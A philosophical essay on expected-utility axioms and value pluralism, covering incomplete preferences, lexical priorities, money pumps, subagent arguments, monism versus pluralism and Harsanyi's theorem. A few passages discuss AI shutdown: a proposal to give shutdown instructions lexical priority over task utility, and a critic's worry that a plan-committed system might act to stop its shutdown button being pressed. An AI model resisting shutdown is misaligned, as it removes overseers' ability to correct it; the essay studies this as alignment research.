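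Gaps in the officials' preferences cause a problem when they compare gambles. Suppose one project leads to (6, 3) if a coin lands heads and (3, 6) if it lands tails, while a rival leads to (2, 6) on heads and (6, 2) on tails. However the coin lands, the officials will have no preference between the two results. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that conflict here. Stochastic Dominance requires the officials to prefer the first project, because it gives them the same chances of better results, with (6, 3) in place of (6, 2) and (3, 6) in place of (2, 6). Statewise Maximality permits them not to disprefer the second, because they are certain not to disprefer its result to the first's. Both utility functions rank the first project higher, as Stochastic Dominance requires, with an expected score of 13.5 against 12. Officials who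 want a set of utility functions to represent their preferences therefore can't always compare gambles one coin result at a time.

### A value with absolute priority

Now suppose the authority can compare everything but puts the marsh's survival first. It ranks lotteries by the probability that the marsh survives, and considers the boardwalk only when those probabilities are equal. This is called a lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words by the first letter and then by the second. The three outcomes are that the marsh survives with a boardwalk, survives without one, or is lost.

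Continuity fails here. The best outcome is that the marsh survives with a boardwalk, the middle one is that it survives without a boardwalk, and the worst is that it is lost. Any gamble with a chance of losing the marsh is worse than the middle outcome, and a gamble with no such chance guarantees the best outcome, so no gamble between the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 still represent the authority's ranking of the three sure outcomes, but no real-valued function represents its ranking of lotteries. The reason is the same as in Debreu's result that the lexical order on the plane has no such function. For each survival probability s above zero, there is a lottery that always includes the boardwalk if the marsh survives and another that never does. The authority prefers the first, so a function that represented its preferences would give that lottery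 a higher number, leaving an interval between the two numbers. Both lotteries with a higher s beat both lotteries with a lower s, so the intervals for different values of s can't overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so every value of s would need a different one. That is impossible, because there are uncountably many values of s and only countably many rational numbers.

An ordered list of utilities can represent this authority's preferences. The first function gives 1 to survival and 0 to loss, and the second gives 1 to survival with a boardwalk and 0 to everything else. The authority prefers whichever lottery has the higher expectation on the first function, and uses the second to break ties. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence always have a representation of this kind, even if they violate continuity. The list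 is finite when there are finitely many outcomes.

Lexical priorities are common in ethics, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon want to build them into AI systems (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, 2025). If a system adds the utility of finishing its task to the utility of obeying an instruction to shut down, a valuable enough task will outweigh the instruction. They propose giving the instruction lexical priority, so that no task can outweigh it.

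Nearly every decision slightly changes the probability that the marsh survives. Building a ticket office, for example, uses money that could have gone to flood defences. An authority with this ranking would therefore hardly ever let access decide anything. It may accept that, and agents who break continuity seem hard to exploit. Gustafsson sets out to defend all the vNM axioms by showing that agents who break them can lose money for nothing, but offers only "almost" such an argument for continuity.

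### A preference for the coin toss

In the earlier product example, the authority breaks independence by multiplying its expected amounts of species and access. It is indifferent between the plans (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both score 0, but prefers a fair coin flip between them, which scores 0.25 because it gives an expected 0.5 of each.

An authority that maximises the expected product, and so satisfies the axioms, scores the flip at 0, because one of the amounts is 0 however the coin lands. It wants the amounts to be balanced in the result, whereas the authority that multiplies expectations accepts balance in the expected amounts.

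The authority that multiplies expectations still ranks every lottery by a single function, the product of expected amounts. However, no assignment of numbers to outcomes gives the same ranking when the numbers are averaged over each lottery. So a consistent ranking needn't have an expected utility function, but a defender of the scalar claim can reply that the authority still pursues one quantity, the product. The defender can't give that reply for the officials with gaps or the authority with a lexical priority, because no real-valued function represents either of them.

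The preference for tossing also causes trouble after the toss. Suppose the authority gets one free flip and it lands on species. The authority now has (1, 0), which scores 0. Someone offers to flip again but will deduct 0.1 from whichever amount the authority wins. The new flip gives an expected 0.45 of each value and scores 0.2025, so the authority accepts. It would also have accepted if the first flip had landed on access. Either way, it gives up 0.1 for an even chance it had already had for free. By its own measure, the plan of keeping the first result was better, scoring 0.25 before that flip. The authority could refuse the second flip because each value has already had its chance, but then its choice depends on what happened earlier as well as on the lotteries still available.

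### How a money pump works

Money-pump arguments rely on this kind of loss. As Gustafsson defines it, a money-pump argument shows that an agent who violates some requirement, but is otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face. The classic target is cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

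A pluralist can form cyclic preferences without meaning to. Suppose the authority gives the marsh's survival priority but ignores differences of less than one percentage point, so that tiny risks don't decide everything. The marsh has an 88.4% chance of surviving with a long boardwalk, 89.2% with a short one, and 90% with none. The authority prefers the long boardwalk to the short one, and the short one to none, because each difference in risk is only 0.8 points. But it prefers none to the long one, because that difference is 1.6 points.

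Suppose it has permission for the long boardwalk, and a developer who holds the other permits offers to trade:

1. The developer offers no boardwalk in exchange for the long one, and the authority accepts.
2. The developer offers the short one in exchange for none, and the authority accepts.
3. The developer offers the long one in exchange for the short one, plus a small fee. The authority accepts, and is back where it started, minus the fee.

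This version works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the authority knows all three offers in advance, it can see that it would pay at the third, so accepting the short boardwalk at the second would leave it with the long one minus the fee. It prefers no boardwalk to that, so it makes the first trade, refuses the second and loses nothing.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by asking for the payment first. The authority again starts with the long boardwalk, and the developer offers to go away for a small fee. If the authority refuses, it can swap for the short boardwalk, which ends the offers. If it refuses that too, it can swap for no boardwalk. It would accept this last offer, since it prefers none to the long one. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between the short boardwalk and none, and the authority would take the short one. This makes the first offer effectively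 a choice between the long boardwalk minus the fee and the short boardwalk. If the fee is small enough, the authority pays it, although it could have kept the long boardwalk for free by refusing every offer.

Looking ahead makes things worse here. The argument needs only modest assumptions about the authority's trust in its own later choices, because taking the recommended offer always ends the dealings. This is a good reason to give up the one-point threshold. However, the officials with gaps in their preferences do not have cyclic preferences, and neither does the authority with a strict lexical priority.

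### The weaker pump for gaps

Suppose the officials hold the plan (6, 3). They have no preference between it and (2, 6), so they may agree to swap. They also have no preference between (2, 6) and (6, 2), so they may agree to swap again. If they make both swaps, they end up with (6, 2), having lost a point of access and gained nothing.

Nothing compels them to make either trade, though. Gustafsson calls a pump of this sort non-forcing, and admits that it makes a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up merely having swapped one plan for the other. He therefore constructs a longer pump that is meant to leave the agent no way out. With the officials' plans, it offers these choices in order:

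1. Settle for (6, 2.5), or go on.
2. Settle for (6, 2), or go on.
3. Settle for (2, 6), or go on.
4. Keep (6, 3), or take (2, 5.5).

At the fourth step the officials prefer neither option, so they might take either. At the third step, going on could leave them with (2, 5.5), which is worse than (2, 6), and couldn't give them anything they prefer to (2, 6). Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to run that risk with no possible gain, so they would settle. At the second step they are therefore choosing between (6, 2) and (2, 6), and might take either. At the first step, going on could leave them with (6, 2), which is worse than (6, 2.5), and couldn't give them anything they prefer to (6, 2.5). So they settle for (6, 2.5), even though they could have kept (6, 3) by refusing three times.

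The argument depends on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Without it, the officials could hardly regard (2, 5.5) as acceptable at the fourth step, one step after turning down (2, 6). Gustafsson defends the principle by arguing that an option the agent can no longer get is a sunk cost. On this view, since (2, 6) is no longer available at the last step, only the preference between the remaining options should count.

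He also answers the complaint that nobody could have a view on every pair of options. As he understands completeness, an agent only needs to be disposed to rank any two options when comparing them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This resolves the problem of limited memory but doesn't help the officials, who have compared (6, 2) with (2, 6) and still prefer neither.

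### Policies that avoid the loss

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that agents with gaps follow a policy of never choosing anything they consider worse than an option they have turned down. Officials who follow this policy and have swapped (6, 3) for (2, 6) will refuse to swap again for (6, 2). In the longer pump, they won't take (2, 5.5) once they have turned down (2, 6), so the last step is no longer a risk and they can refuse every offer and keep (6, 3).

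The policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, but it never makes the officials choose something they like less than an available alternative, because it only settles choices in which they have no preference. An agent with circular preferences that tried to escape by sticking to a plan would at some point have to make such a choice.

Looking back isn't always enough. Suppose the officials hold (6, 2) and can swap it for (2, 6), which they can then swap for (6, 3). If they decline the first swap, they never get the second and miss a sure improvement. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent also looks ahead. The agent considers every plan it could now carry out and discards any that is worse than another, along with any it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may choose freely among the rest,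 except that it avoids plans that are worse than an alternative it had earlier. In this example, keeping (6, 2) is worse than ending with (6, 3), so the officials must make the first swap. They can then stop at (2, 6) or go on to (6, 3).

Petersen proves that an agent which follows this rule never carries out a plan it considers worse than another it could have carried out, and extends the result to uncertain events. The proofs don't require completeness or even full transitivity, only Suzumura consistency, which rules out any circle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had argued that rationality requires no more than this, and proposed the rule for single choices on which Petersen builds. An agent that doesn't foresee a later offer can still miss an improvement, even if its preferences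 are complete.

Gustafsson recognises that his argument would fail if an agent's way of breaking ties could make a later choice irrational, and he rejects that possibility because it conflicts with separability. The dispute over completeness is therefore about whether a rational agent may let a rejected option decide between two others that it can't rank. The usual argument for premise 1 is that agents who violate the axioms waste something they want. Officials who follow Petersen's rule waste nothing, so this argument doesn't support completeness. Someone who accepts separability for its own sake can still insist on completeness, but on the basis of separability rather than waste.

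### Would a committee merge into one agent?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued on both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?* (2019) he described an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushroom pizza and will not trade either for the other. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must approve any change. He argued that such committees can represent any non-circular preferences, and that the smallest committee needed has as many members as the ordering has dimensions. The members' utilities amount to the set of functions described above, plus the rule that the committee keeps what it has when members disagree. He suggested financial markets as an example, since traders don't redistribute their wealth among themselves, and thought human behaviour might be another.

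Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, persuaded by Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell imagine having to share a pizza. Lorell gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Wentworth gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. Wentworth will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell will veto one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

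A simplified case shows what the vetoes cost. Suppose it is equally likely that the pair will have mushroom and get an offer of anchovy, or have anchovy and get an offer of pepperoni. Their expected utilities under each policy are:

| Policy | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only mushroom to anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only anchovy to pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

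With both vetoes in place, the pair refuses both swaps, although each member would do better if they accepted both. They therefore have a reason to sign a contract in advance in which each gives up one veto. When some offers are more frequent than others, Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide who gives up a veto, and set the probabilities so that anchovy turns up as often as before while pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. After the contract, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences are complete. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

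They also list weaknesses in the argument. The members look far ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both would sign. If they did look ahead while trading, the value of a mushroom pizza would depend on the chance of swapping it later, so the contract would have to allow for that value changing over time.

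Thornley objected in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, in which the agent evaluates only the current trade and any member can veto it. The table supports his objection. An agent that picks a whole policy in advance, as Petersen's rule requires, will reject the policy of refusing both swaps because accepting both is better on both utilities. It doesn't need to rank the other three policies against each other, since none of them is better than another for both members.

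Once the agent has picked a policy, though, it may look just like an agent with complete preferences. If it accepts both swaps, it acts as if it maximised the sum of the two utilities, which is 4.5 for that policy and at most 4 for the others. A critic of Petersen's article made this complaint in the comments, arguing that the rule completes the preferences at the start instead of gradually. Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to build an AI system that neither resists nor seeks its own shutdown. The critic argued that if such a system picks and sticks to a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it may try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

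Petersen had already addressed a similar worry in the article itself, with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone the other way. He also proves a limit for agents that meet options they had not foreseen. However many choices such an agent faces, there remain options among which its choice is arbitrary, at least one for each group of options that it can compare with one another but not with anything outside the group. (The result assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive.)

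The critic has a point about the shutdown problem, because that problem concerns what the system does after it has picked a plan. But the scalar claim is about what the agent was pursuing when it picked the plan. Another agent with the same preferences could have accepted only the swap to anchovy, and an observer would then have inferred that Lorell's utility has more weight. The inferred weights depend on which acceptable policy the agent happened to adopt, so they can't have been the objective that led it to adopt that policy.

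Gaps in a person's preferences can also look like irrationality. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train the model on the replies. A person who finds the answers incomparable still has to pick one, and may pick the other when shown the same pair again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look less than fully rational to a system that learns from the choices, even if nothing is wrong with the underlying preferences. They recommend letting people report that they can't compare the answers.

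Some of the inconsistency may also be real. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data on choice under uncertainty in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. Theories that use several utility functions drop completeness but keep transitivity, while theories based on regret drop transitivity but keep completeness. Models that drop both are possible in principle, but according to the paper, nobody has yet combined one with an independence axiom in the standard form or tested one against data. Officials whose preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions are therefore more consistent than some of the participants, because their preferences are transitive.

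## Whether one ranking means one value

Many pluralists accept the axioms. Suppose the park authority can compare every pair of lotteries, gives no value absolute priority and has no special liking for coin tosses, so that one utility function represents its preferences. The authority still believes that species and access each matter in their own right. A defender of the scalar claim may reply that the authority misunderstands itself, because an agent with one ranking must be ranking its options by one value.

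### Comparability, commensurability and monism

This reply runs together three theses:

- Comparability. Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Commensurability. The values trade off at definite rates, so some amount of one exactly makes up for a loss of another.
- Monism. Only one thing matters ultimately.

Suppose the authority scores each plan x for species and y for access, and maximises the expected value of U(x, y) = xy. It can compare any two plans, and its values trade off at definite rates. The plans (4, 6) and (3, 8) both have a U of 24, so at (4, 6) gaining two points for access exactly makes up for losing one for species. But the 24 is not a third good that the plan delivers. If the authority moves from (4, 6) to (5, 6), the only improvement is that it protects more species. If multiplying the scores also reflects a concern for balance, the authority has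 three ultimate values, which does not support monism.

Other agents combine the theses differently:

| Agent | Can compare every pair | Has definite exchange rates | What matters ultimately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who can't settle on a rate | No | No | Species and access |
| Authority that puts the marsh's survival first | Yes | No | Survival and access |
| Authority that maximises expected xy | Yes | Yes | Species and access |
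| Hedonist who counts units of pleasure | Yes | Yes | Pleasure |
| Hedonist who can't compare cigars with symphonies | No | No | Pleasure |

The last row comes from a remark by the philosopher Franz Brentano, discussed in Heathwood's *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015). Brentano thought it foolish to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, increased 127 or 1,077 times, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood notes that one pleasure could still be greater than the other. A hedonist might deny even that and still believe that only pleasure matters.

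Heathwood counts values by asking what makes each good thing good. A hedonist who enjoys both coffee and logic proofs gives the same answer for each, that it is pleasant. Someone who values pleasure and knowledge has two answers, even though they could claim to value a single kind of thing, namely anything that is either pleasure or knowledge. Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, likewise counts good-making properties, and excludes "being pleasure or knowledge" because a thing has that property only by being one or the other. The same reasoning excludes "having a U of 24", because a plan has that property only by scoring 4 on species and 6 on access, or some other pair with the same product.

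### When the utility function is a sum

Decision analysts build functions like U using multi-attribute utility theory, on which the standard work is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An analyst lists a client's objectives, finds a measurable attribute for each, such as hectares or visits, and asks the client about trade-offs and gambles until the answers determine U. The objectives have to come first, because U is what the analyst is trying to find.

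The simplest U gives each attribute a score and adds the scores. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone choosing a flat by its size, location and rent. Adding scores overcounts if the attributes overlap. Someone who gives a central flat points for its location, the short commute and the chance to get up later has counted one advantage three times.

Even without overlaps, a sum may not fit. Suppose someone prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500 a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. No sum can produce this pattern, because the same rent adds the same amount to both sides. Preferences are strongly separable if such reversals never happen, that is, if attributes on which two options agree never affect how the agent ranks them. Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences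 over three or more attributes have an additive representation exactly when they are strongly separable. (Two attributes need a stronger condition, and very large sets of options need a technical one.)

Debreu's result covers only sure options. Over gambles, U is a sum only if the agent's ranking depends solely on the chances for each value taken separately. Suppose one coin toss gives (10, 10) or (1, 1), and another gives (10, 1) or (1, 10). Both give an even chance of 10 or 1 on species, and the same on access, so an agent whose U is a sum must consider them equally good. The authority that maximises expected xy scores them at 50.5 and 10, so its U is not a sum, even though log x + log y ranks all sure plans with positive scores the same way. Under a weaker condition, the agent's ranking of gambles over one value does not depend on the level at which the other is fixed. With two values,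 U is then a score for each plus, in general, a term that multiplies the two scores.

An agent whose U isn't a sum may have more values than those listed, the textbook suggests, although the interaction between its values may make it seem closer to having just one. The textbook's example is someone who cares about their own pleasure and that of three friends, and who likes everyone to have the same amount. They prefer (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but also (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2), so whether they want the last friend to have more pleasure depends on how much the others have. One way to read this failure of separability is that the list leaves out something the person cares about, in this case equality, and should be extended to include it.

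### Does a comparison need a common value?

Monists argue that comparing values requires a single, more basic value. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, calls this the Incomparability Argument. According to the argument, an agent can weigh two things only by some standard on which one of them does better. If species and access were both ultimate values, nothing more basic could supply that standard. So an authority that can rank its plans must have a more basic value, and pluralists must give up on rational choice whenever their values conflict.

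Isaiah Berlin, among others, accepted much of this and thought some conflicts have no rational solution. Bernard Williams rejected the underlying assumption that two considerations need a third in order to be weighed, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports he considered "utterly baseless". People weigh beauty against cost, for example, without treating either as a case of something else. But this doesn't explain what they are judging when they decide that the beauty is worth the money. Some pluralists appeal to practical wisdom, a trained ability to see which option is better, but Blum objects that they still have to explain what "better" means if it doesn't mean better in some respect.

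Chang accepts that things can only be compared in some respect, but denies that this respect has to be more basic than the values being compared. Blum explains this with her example of a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. One is highly original but knows little history of philosophy. The other is unoriginal and slightly better on the history. The department should hire the first, because she has more philosophical talent. Chang calls talent a covering value, meaning that it has the conflicting values as parts and determines their relative weight. Many covering values have no name, such as whatever a court uses to weigh justice against mercy.

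Blum uses the idea of grounding, from recent metaphysics, to argue that this doesn't concede the argument to the monist. Grounding is the relation people express with "in virtue of", as when a glass is fragile in virtue of its molecular structure. It is a non-causal form of explanation, and it runs in only one direction. The candidate is talented in virtue of her originality, her clarity and so on, but she isn't original in virtue of being talented. Blum counts a value as fundamental if no other value grounds it, so talent is less fundamental than originality, even though talent is the standard of comparison. Blum thinks there may even be one covering value above all the others, though Chang is sceptical. Such a value would explain why philosophy departments should look for philosophical talent and not musical talent, but it would still depend on the values below it.

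The pluralist's best reply to the scalar claim is that U can measure a single covering value, perhaps a nameless one, without that value explaining why species and access are good. A plan has more of the covering value because it does better by species or by access. Monism requires the opposite, that species and access are good because they contribute to something else. An authority that protects the marsh only for the sake of human well-being is monist in this sense, and it could have exactly the same U as a pluralist authority. The axioms constrain only the ranking, which is the same for both.

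Amartya Sen made a related point about utility itself. According to the encyclopedia, he argued in *Plural Utility* (1981) that utilitarians can take a "vector view", on which utilities differ in quality as well as quantity, even though the utilitarian tradition looks monist. He read John Stuart Mill, who ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body, as a pluralist of this sort. He added that people who identify value with satisfied desires can be pluralists too, since different desires may have different sorts of value. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, so on this view (4, 6) and (3, 8) are different utilities even if the agent is indifferent between them.

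Monists can answer that the listed qualities are only sources of a single value. In the encyclopedia's illustration, painting a picture produces beauty, reading a book produces knowledge, and both beauty and knowledge produce value. If each source adds less value the more of it there is, a monist can explain much of why people's choices are complex, including why they will give up a lot of one thing for a little of another. This fairly answers anyone who infers pluralism from complicated trade-offs, but the shape of U is no evidence for monism either, since a pluralist could have the same curves.

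A second answer is what Blum calls moderate monism, the view that there is one fundamental value but it comes in kinds that matter differently. Moderate monists must explain why these are kinds of one value and not several values under one name. Blum compares two ways the general can relate to the specific. A ball is coloured in virtue of being red, but a figure isn't a rectangle in virtue of being a square. It is a square partly in virtue of being a rectangle and partly because its sides are equal. Moderate monists should say that being pleasant is like being a rectangle. The pleasure of a lifetime's achievement and the pleasure of ice cream are both pleasant, and each has a further quality that sets it apart.

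Pleasantness is a feature that every pleasure has and that people can recognise before they rank anything. Having a high U is more like being coloured, because a plan has a high U because of its particular scores, just as an object is coloured because it is red or blue. The vNM theorem doesn't provide a feature that species and access share, so a monist would have to identify one, such as a contribution to human well-being, and show that the park authority values both for that feature.

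Monists also claim to explain more. Someone who lists accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and friendship as the basic goods should be able to say why these five belong on the list and others don't. But if one feature explains why they all belong, the theory has become monist. Pluralists can ask in return why the monist's one good is good, and Heathwood doubts that this question is any easier. Even if this argument supports hedonism, it doesn't apply to U. Pleasure might explain why friendship is on the list, but U only records how the authority trades off species and access, so it can't explain why they are on the authority's list.

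The axioms do threaten one kind of pluralism. Tucker distinguishes weak pluralism, on which several properties make things good, from strong pluralism, on which there are several irreducible kinds of goodness. He argues that no scale could measure two irreducible kinds at once. One could add them, as one could add a person's temperature in Fahrenheit to their IQ, but the total would measure neither. If he is right, strong pluralists can't accept that one ranking by goodness covers all options. Weak pluralists can, and they can also accept theories on which people should produce as much good as possible. G. E. Moore was a weak pluralist. He thought pleasure, beauty and personal affection all have the same property of goodness, in different amounts.

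The encyclopedia classifies Moore as a monist at the most basic level because he believed in a single property of goodness. Someone could say that the axioms lead an agent towards monism in this sense. But such an agent can still care about species and access for their own sakes, which is all the authority said.

### Regret after the right choice

The second reading of the scalar claim also has to account for regret. In Blum's example, a mayor decides that building a highway through a forest is best overall because it will relieve traffic, but she regrets the loss of the forest. Her regret seems reasonable even though she would make the same choice again. Pluralists can explain it, since shorter journeys don't replace what was valuable about the forest. If the options differed only in how much of one value they supplied, she would be regretting that she had chosen more of it.

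Michael Stocker's example, which Heathwood discusses, is a choice between lying on a beach and talking philosophy. Even if the beach would make for the better day, it seems sensible for someone who chooses it to feel that they have missed some insight. By contrast, someone who chooses a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one, when the large is better, has no reason to miss the medium.

Monists have offered at least four replies:

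- Thomas Hurka points to who benefits. If someone can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another, they should choose the ten, but they can regret that the first person gets nothing. The encyclopedia objects that this isn't a moral loss on the monist's own theory, because only the amount of pleasure counts morally.
- Ole Moen attributes the regret to emotional attachment. Blum replies that an uninvolved observer, with no attachment to the forest, would also think that the mayor had something to regret.
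- Others say that the reasonable regret is about not being able to have both options. Heathwood notes that one can't have both milkshakes either, and yet nobody confuses that with a reason to regret choosing the large one.
- Moderate monists say that the lost pleasure was of a different kind. The pleasures of a beach and of a conversation are so unlike that someone may miss one while enjoying the other.

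The last reply is the most successful. Heathwood observes that a monist can account for missing a different pleasure in the same way that a pluralist accounts for missing a different good, and that the regret seems less reasonable as the two pleasures become more alike. Regret therefore doesn't settle whether moderate monism or pluralism is right, but it does count against the cruder view that only the total matters. An official who cared only about the value of U would have no reason to miss the species after choosing the plan with the highest U.

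Regret is also a problem for premise 4, the appeal to parsimony. If outcomes are described fully enough, the mayor and an official who cares only about the total could choose alike in every situation, including any choice about replanting trees. They would still have reason to regret different things. Parsimony is a reason to prefer the single value only if choices are all that needs explaining.

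Defenders of moderate monism also have to explain why some pleasures count for more than others, and how many ice creams, if any, would outweigh a lifetime's achievement. Blum suggests that a full account of the nature of pleasure would settle this, but he only sketches one. He concludes that both moderate positions are tenable. Pluralists seem to him better able to explain why knowledge and a selfless act are valuable in such different ways. Monists have the simpler theory, although he thinks simplicity matters only to people who deny that natural facts ground values. Monism may therefore be true, but the case for it depends on considerations like these, not on the consistency of anyone's preferences.

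### Harsanyi's theorem and the meaning of well-being

Philosophers and economists have had a parallel dispute about whether a theorem can reveal what is valuable. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi offered a proof of one part of utilitarianism, the claim that the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Greaves sets out the proof's assumptions for a fixed population in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Lotteries are ranked by how good they are overall and, separately, by how good they are for each person. All these rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the expected sum of people's vNM utilities represents the overall ranking, given a suitable choice of scale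 for each person.

Each lottery yields a list of expected utilities, one for each person. Two lotteries with the same list are equally good for everyone and so equally good overall, so overall utility depends only on the list. When two lotteries are mixed in some proportion, their lists average in that proportion, and so do their overall utilities. Overall utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The weights can then be absorbed into the choice of scale for each person's utility.

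Harsanyi's theorem also applies to an agent with several values, if values take the place of people. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, describe this translation for any concept with several dimensions, such as democracy, biodiversity or goodness. Harsanyi's theorem assumes more than the fungibility theorem, because it requires the overall ranking to satisfy the axioms. It also gives one set of weights for every lottery. But it doesn't cover every consistent pluralist. The authority that maximises expected xy violates the condition about what is better for everyone, because it prefers (4, 4) for certain to a coin toss that gives more of both values on average.

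The translation also requires every value to have its own vNM scale. Hedden and Nebel doubt that all the dimensions of a concept allow the same kind of measurement. Pleasure might have a true zero, as length does. Preference satisfaction might have meaningful differences but no true zero, like temperature in Celsius. Instances of contemplating beauty might only be rankable from better to worse. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya appears to show that no acceptable rule could combine such scales into one ranking. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement.

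Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics for the sake of argument but denied that it established utilitarianism. Harsanyi had shown that a sum of vNM utilities represents the overall good, but not that vNM utility measures well-being. Suppose two people could have well-being of 4 each, or 9 and 0, and that each person's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. The sums of vNM utility are 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 0 = 3, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal outcome higher. But total well-being is 8 in the equal outcome and 9 in the unequal one, so a utilitarian should favour the unequal one. On this objection, the sum represents a ranking without measuring anyone's well-being.

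Harsanyi answered that Sen was proposing to act as a utilitarian while using words that hid the fact. Greaves admits that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but she thinks he was right not to grasp it. She asks what makes 4 and 9 the correct amounts of well-being. People knew which lives were better than others long before decision theory, but she doubts that their talk of "well-being" determined how much better. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. The sensible response is to choose a meaning and then answer the question. She thinks Harsanyi did this for "well-being", and that his theorem then supports utilitarianism, or at least a version that may weight people differently.

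Someone who sides with Sen needs another way to determine the amounts. Greaves considers counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measuring whatever in the brain underlies happiness. She objects that such a scale needn't reflect how much a change matters. For example, there could be many distinguishable levels between two very happy states and few between two miserable ones. The vNM scale at least comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" either already referred to a quantity on the vNM scale or had no definite meaning on this point.

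Greaves's reply gives the scalar claim some support. If she is right, it may be partly a choice of words which scale measures "overall value", and U is a reasonable choice. Critics often dismiss U as a mere representation, as though the true amounts of value lay elsewhere, but the authority that maximises expected xy may have had no settled idea of how much better one plan is than another. The plans (1, 1), (10, 1) and (10, 10) score 0, 1 and 2 on the scale that adds base-10 logarithms, so the two improvements are equal. On the vNM scale they score 1, 10 and 100, so the second improvement is ten times the first.

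But her argument is about how to put numbers on an order of better and worse, not about what makes things better. Pleasure, knowledge and friendship might each make a life go better in its own right. The vNM scale would then measure how good they make it together, "well-being" would name the combined result, and Harsanyi's theorem would still hold.

Greaves's defence also depends on a rule that counts against the scalar claim. She allows a new definition to settle what earlier usage left open, but not to make true what earlier usage made false. The authority may have left open how much better one plan is than another, but not whether species matter in their own right. Calling U its only ultimate value would contradict what it already meant by "value", so by Greaves's rule the claim would no longer be about value in that sense.

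## Whether the representing function is what drives the agent

An authority with two ultimate values may still make its decisions using one quantity, for example if its officials always adopt the plan with the highest total score. So a defender of the scalar claim can grant that one ranking doesn't imply one value and still hold that some single quantity must be producing the ranking.

### Two clerks who choose alike

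Suppose the authority has two clerks, Ruth and Tom. Each holds one plan, looks at the alternatives one at a time, and swaps whenever an alternative is better. Every plan has a score for species and a score for access, both above zero. Ruth multiplies a plan's two scores and swaps if the alternative's product is larger. Tom never multiplies the scores. He works out separately the factor by which each score would rise or fall. If one would rise and the other fall, he swaps when the rise is by the larger factor.

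For a swap from (4, 6) to (6, 5), Tom finds that species rises by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 and access falls by a factor of 6/5 = 1.2, so he swaps. Ruth compares 24 with 30 and swaps too. In fact they always agree. If moving from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) raises species and lowers access, Tom swaps when

x₂/x₁ > y₁/y₂.

Multiplying both sides by x₁y₂, which is positive, gives

x₂y₂ > x₁y₁,

which is Ruth's condition. The same steps work if access rises and species falls, and if one value rises while the other stays level or rises too, both clerks swap. (Tom has to measure a fall as the old score divided by the new one. Ordinary percentages would mislead him. Moving from (4, 10) to (6, 6) gains 50% on species and loses only 40% on access, but the product drops from 40 to 36.)

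The function xy therefore represents both clerks' rankings of sure plans, although only Ruth calculates it. If someone asks Tom how good a single plan is, he has nothing to calculate. This difference could show up in their notes or in their mistakes. Suppose both round every result to the nearest whole number. Ruth still swaps (4, 6) for (5, 5), because 25 is more than 24. Tom's factors are 1.25 and 1.2, which both round to 1, so he keeps (4, 6). But a representation theorem takes only a ranking as input, and the clerks have the same ranking when they make no mistakes.

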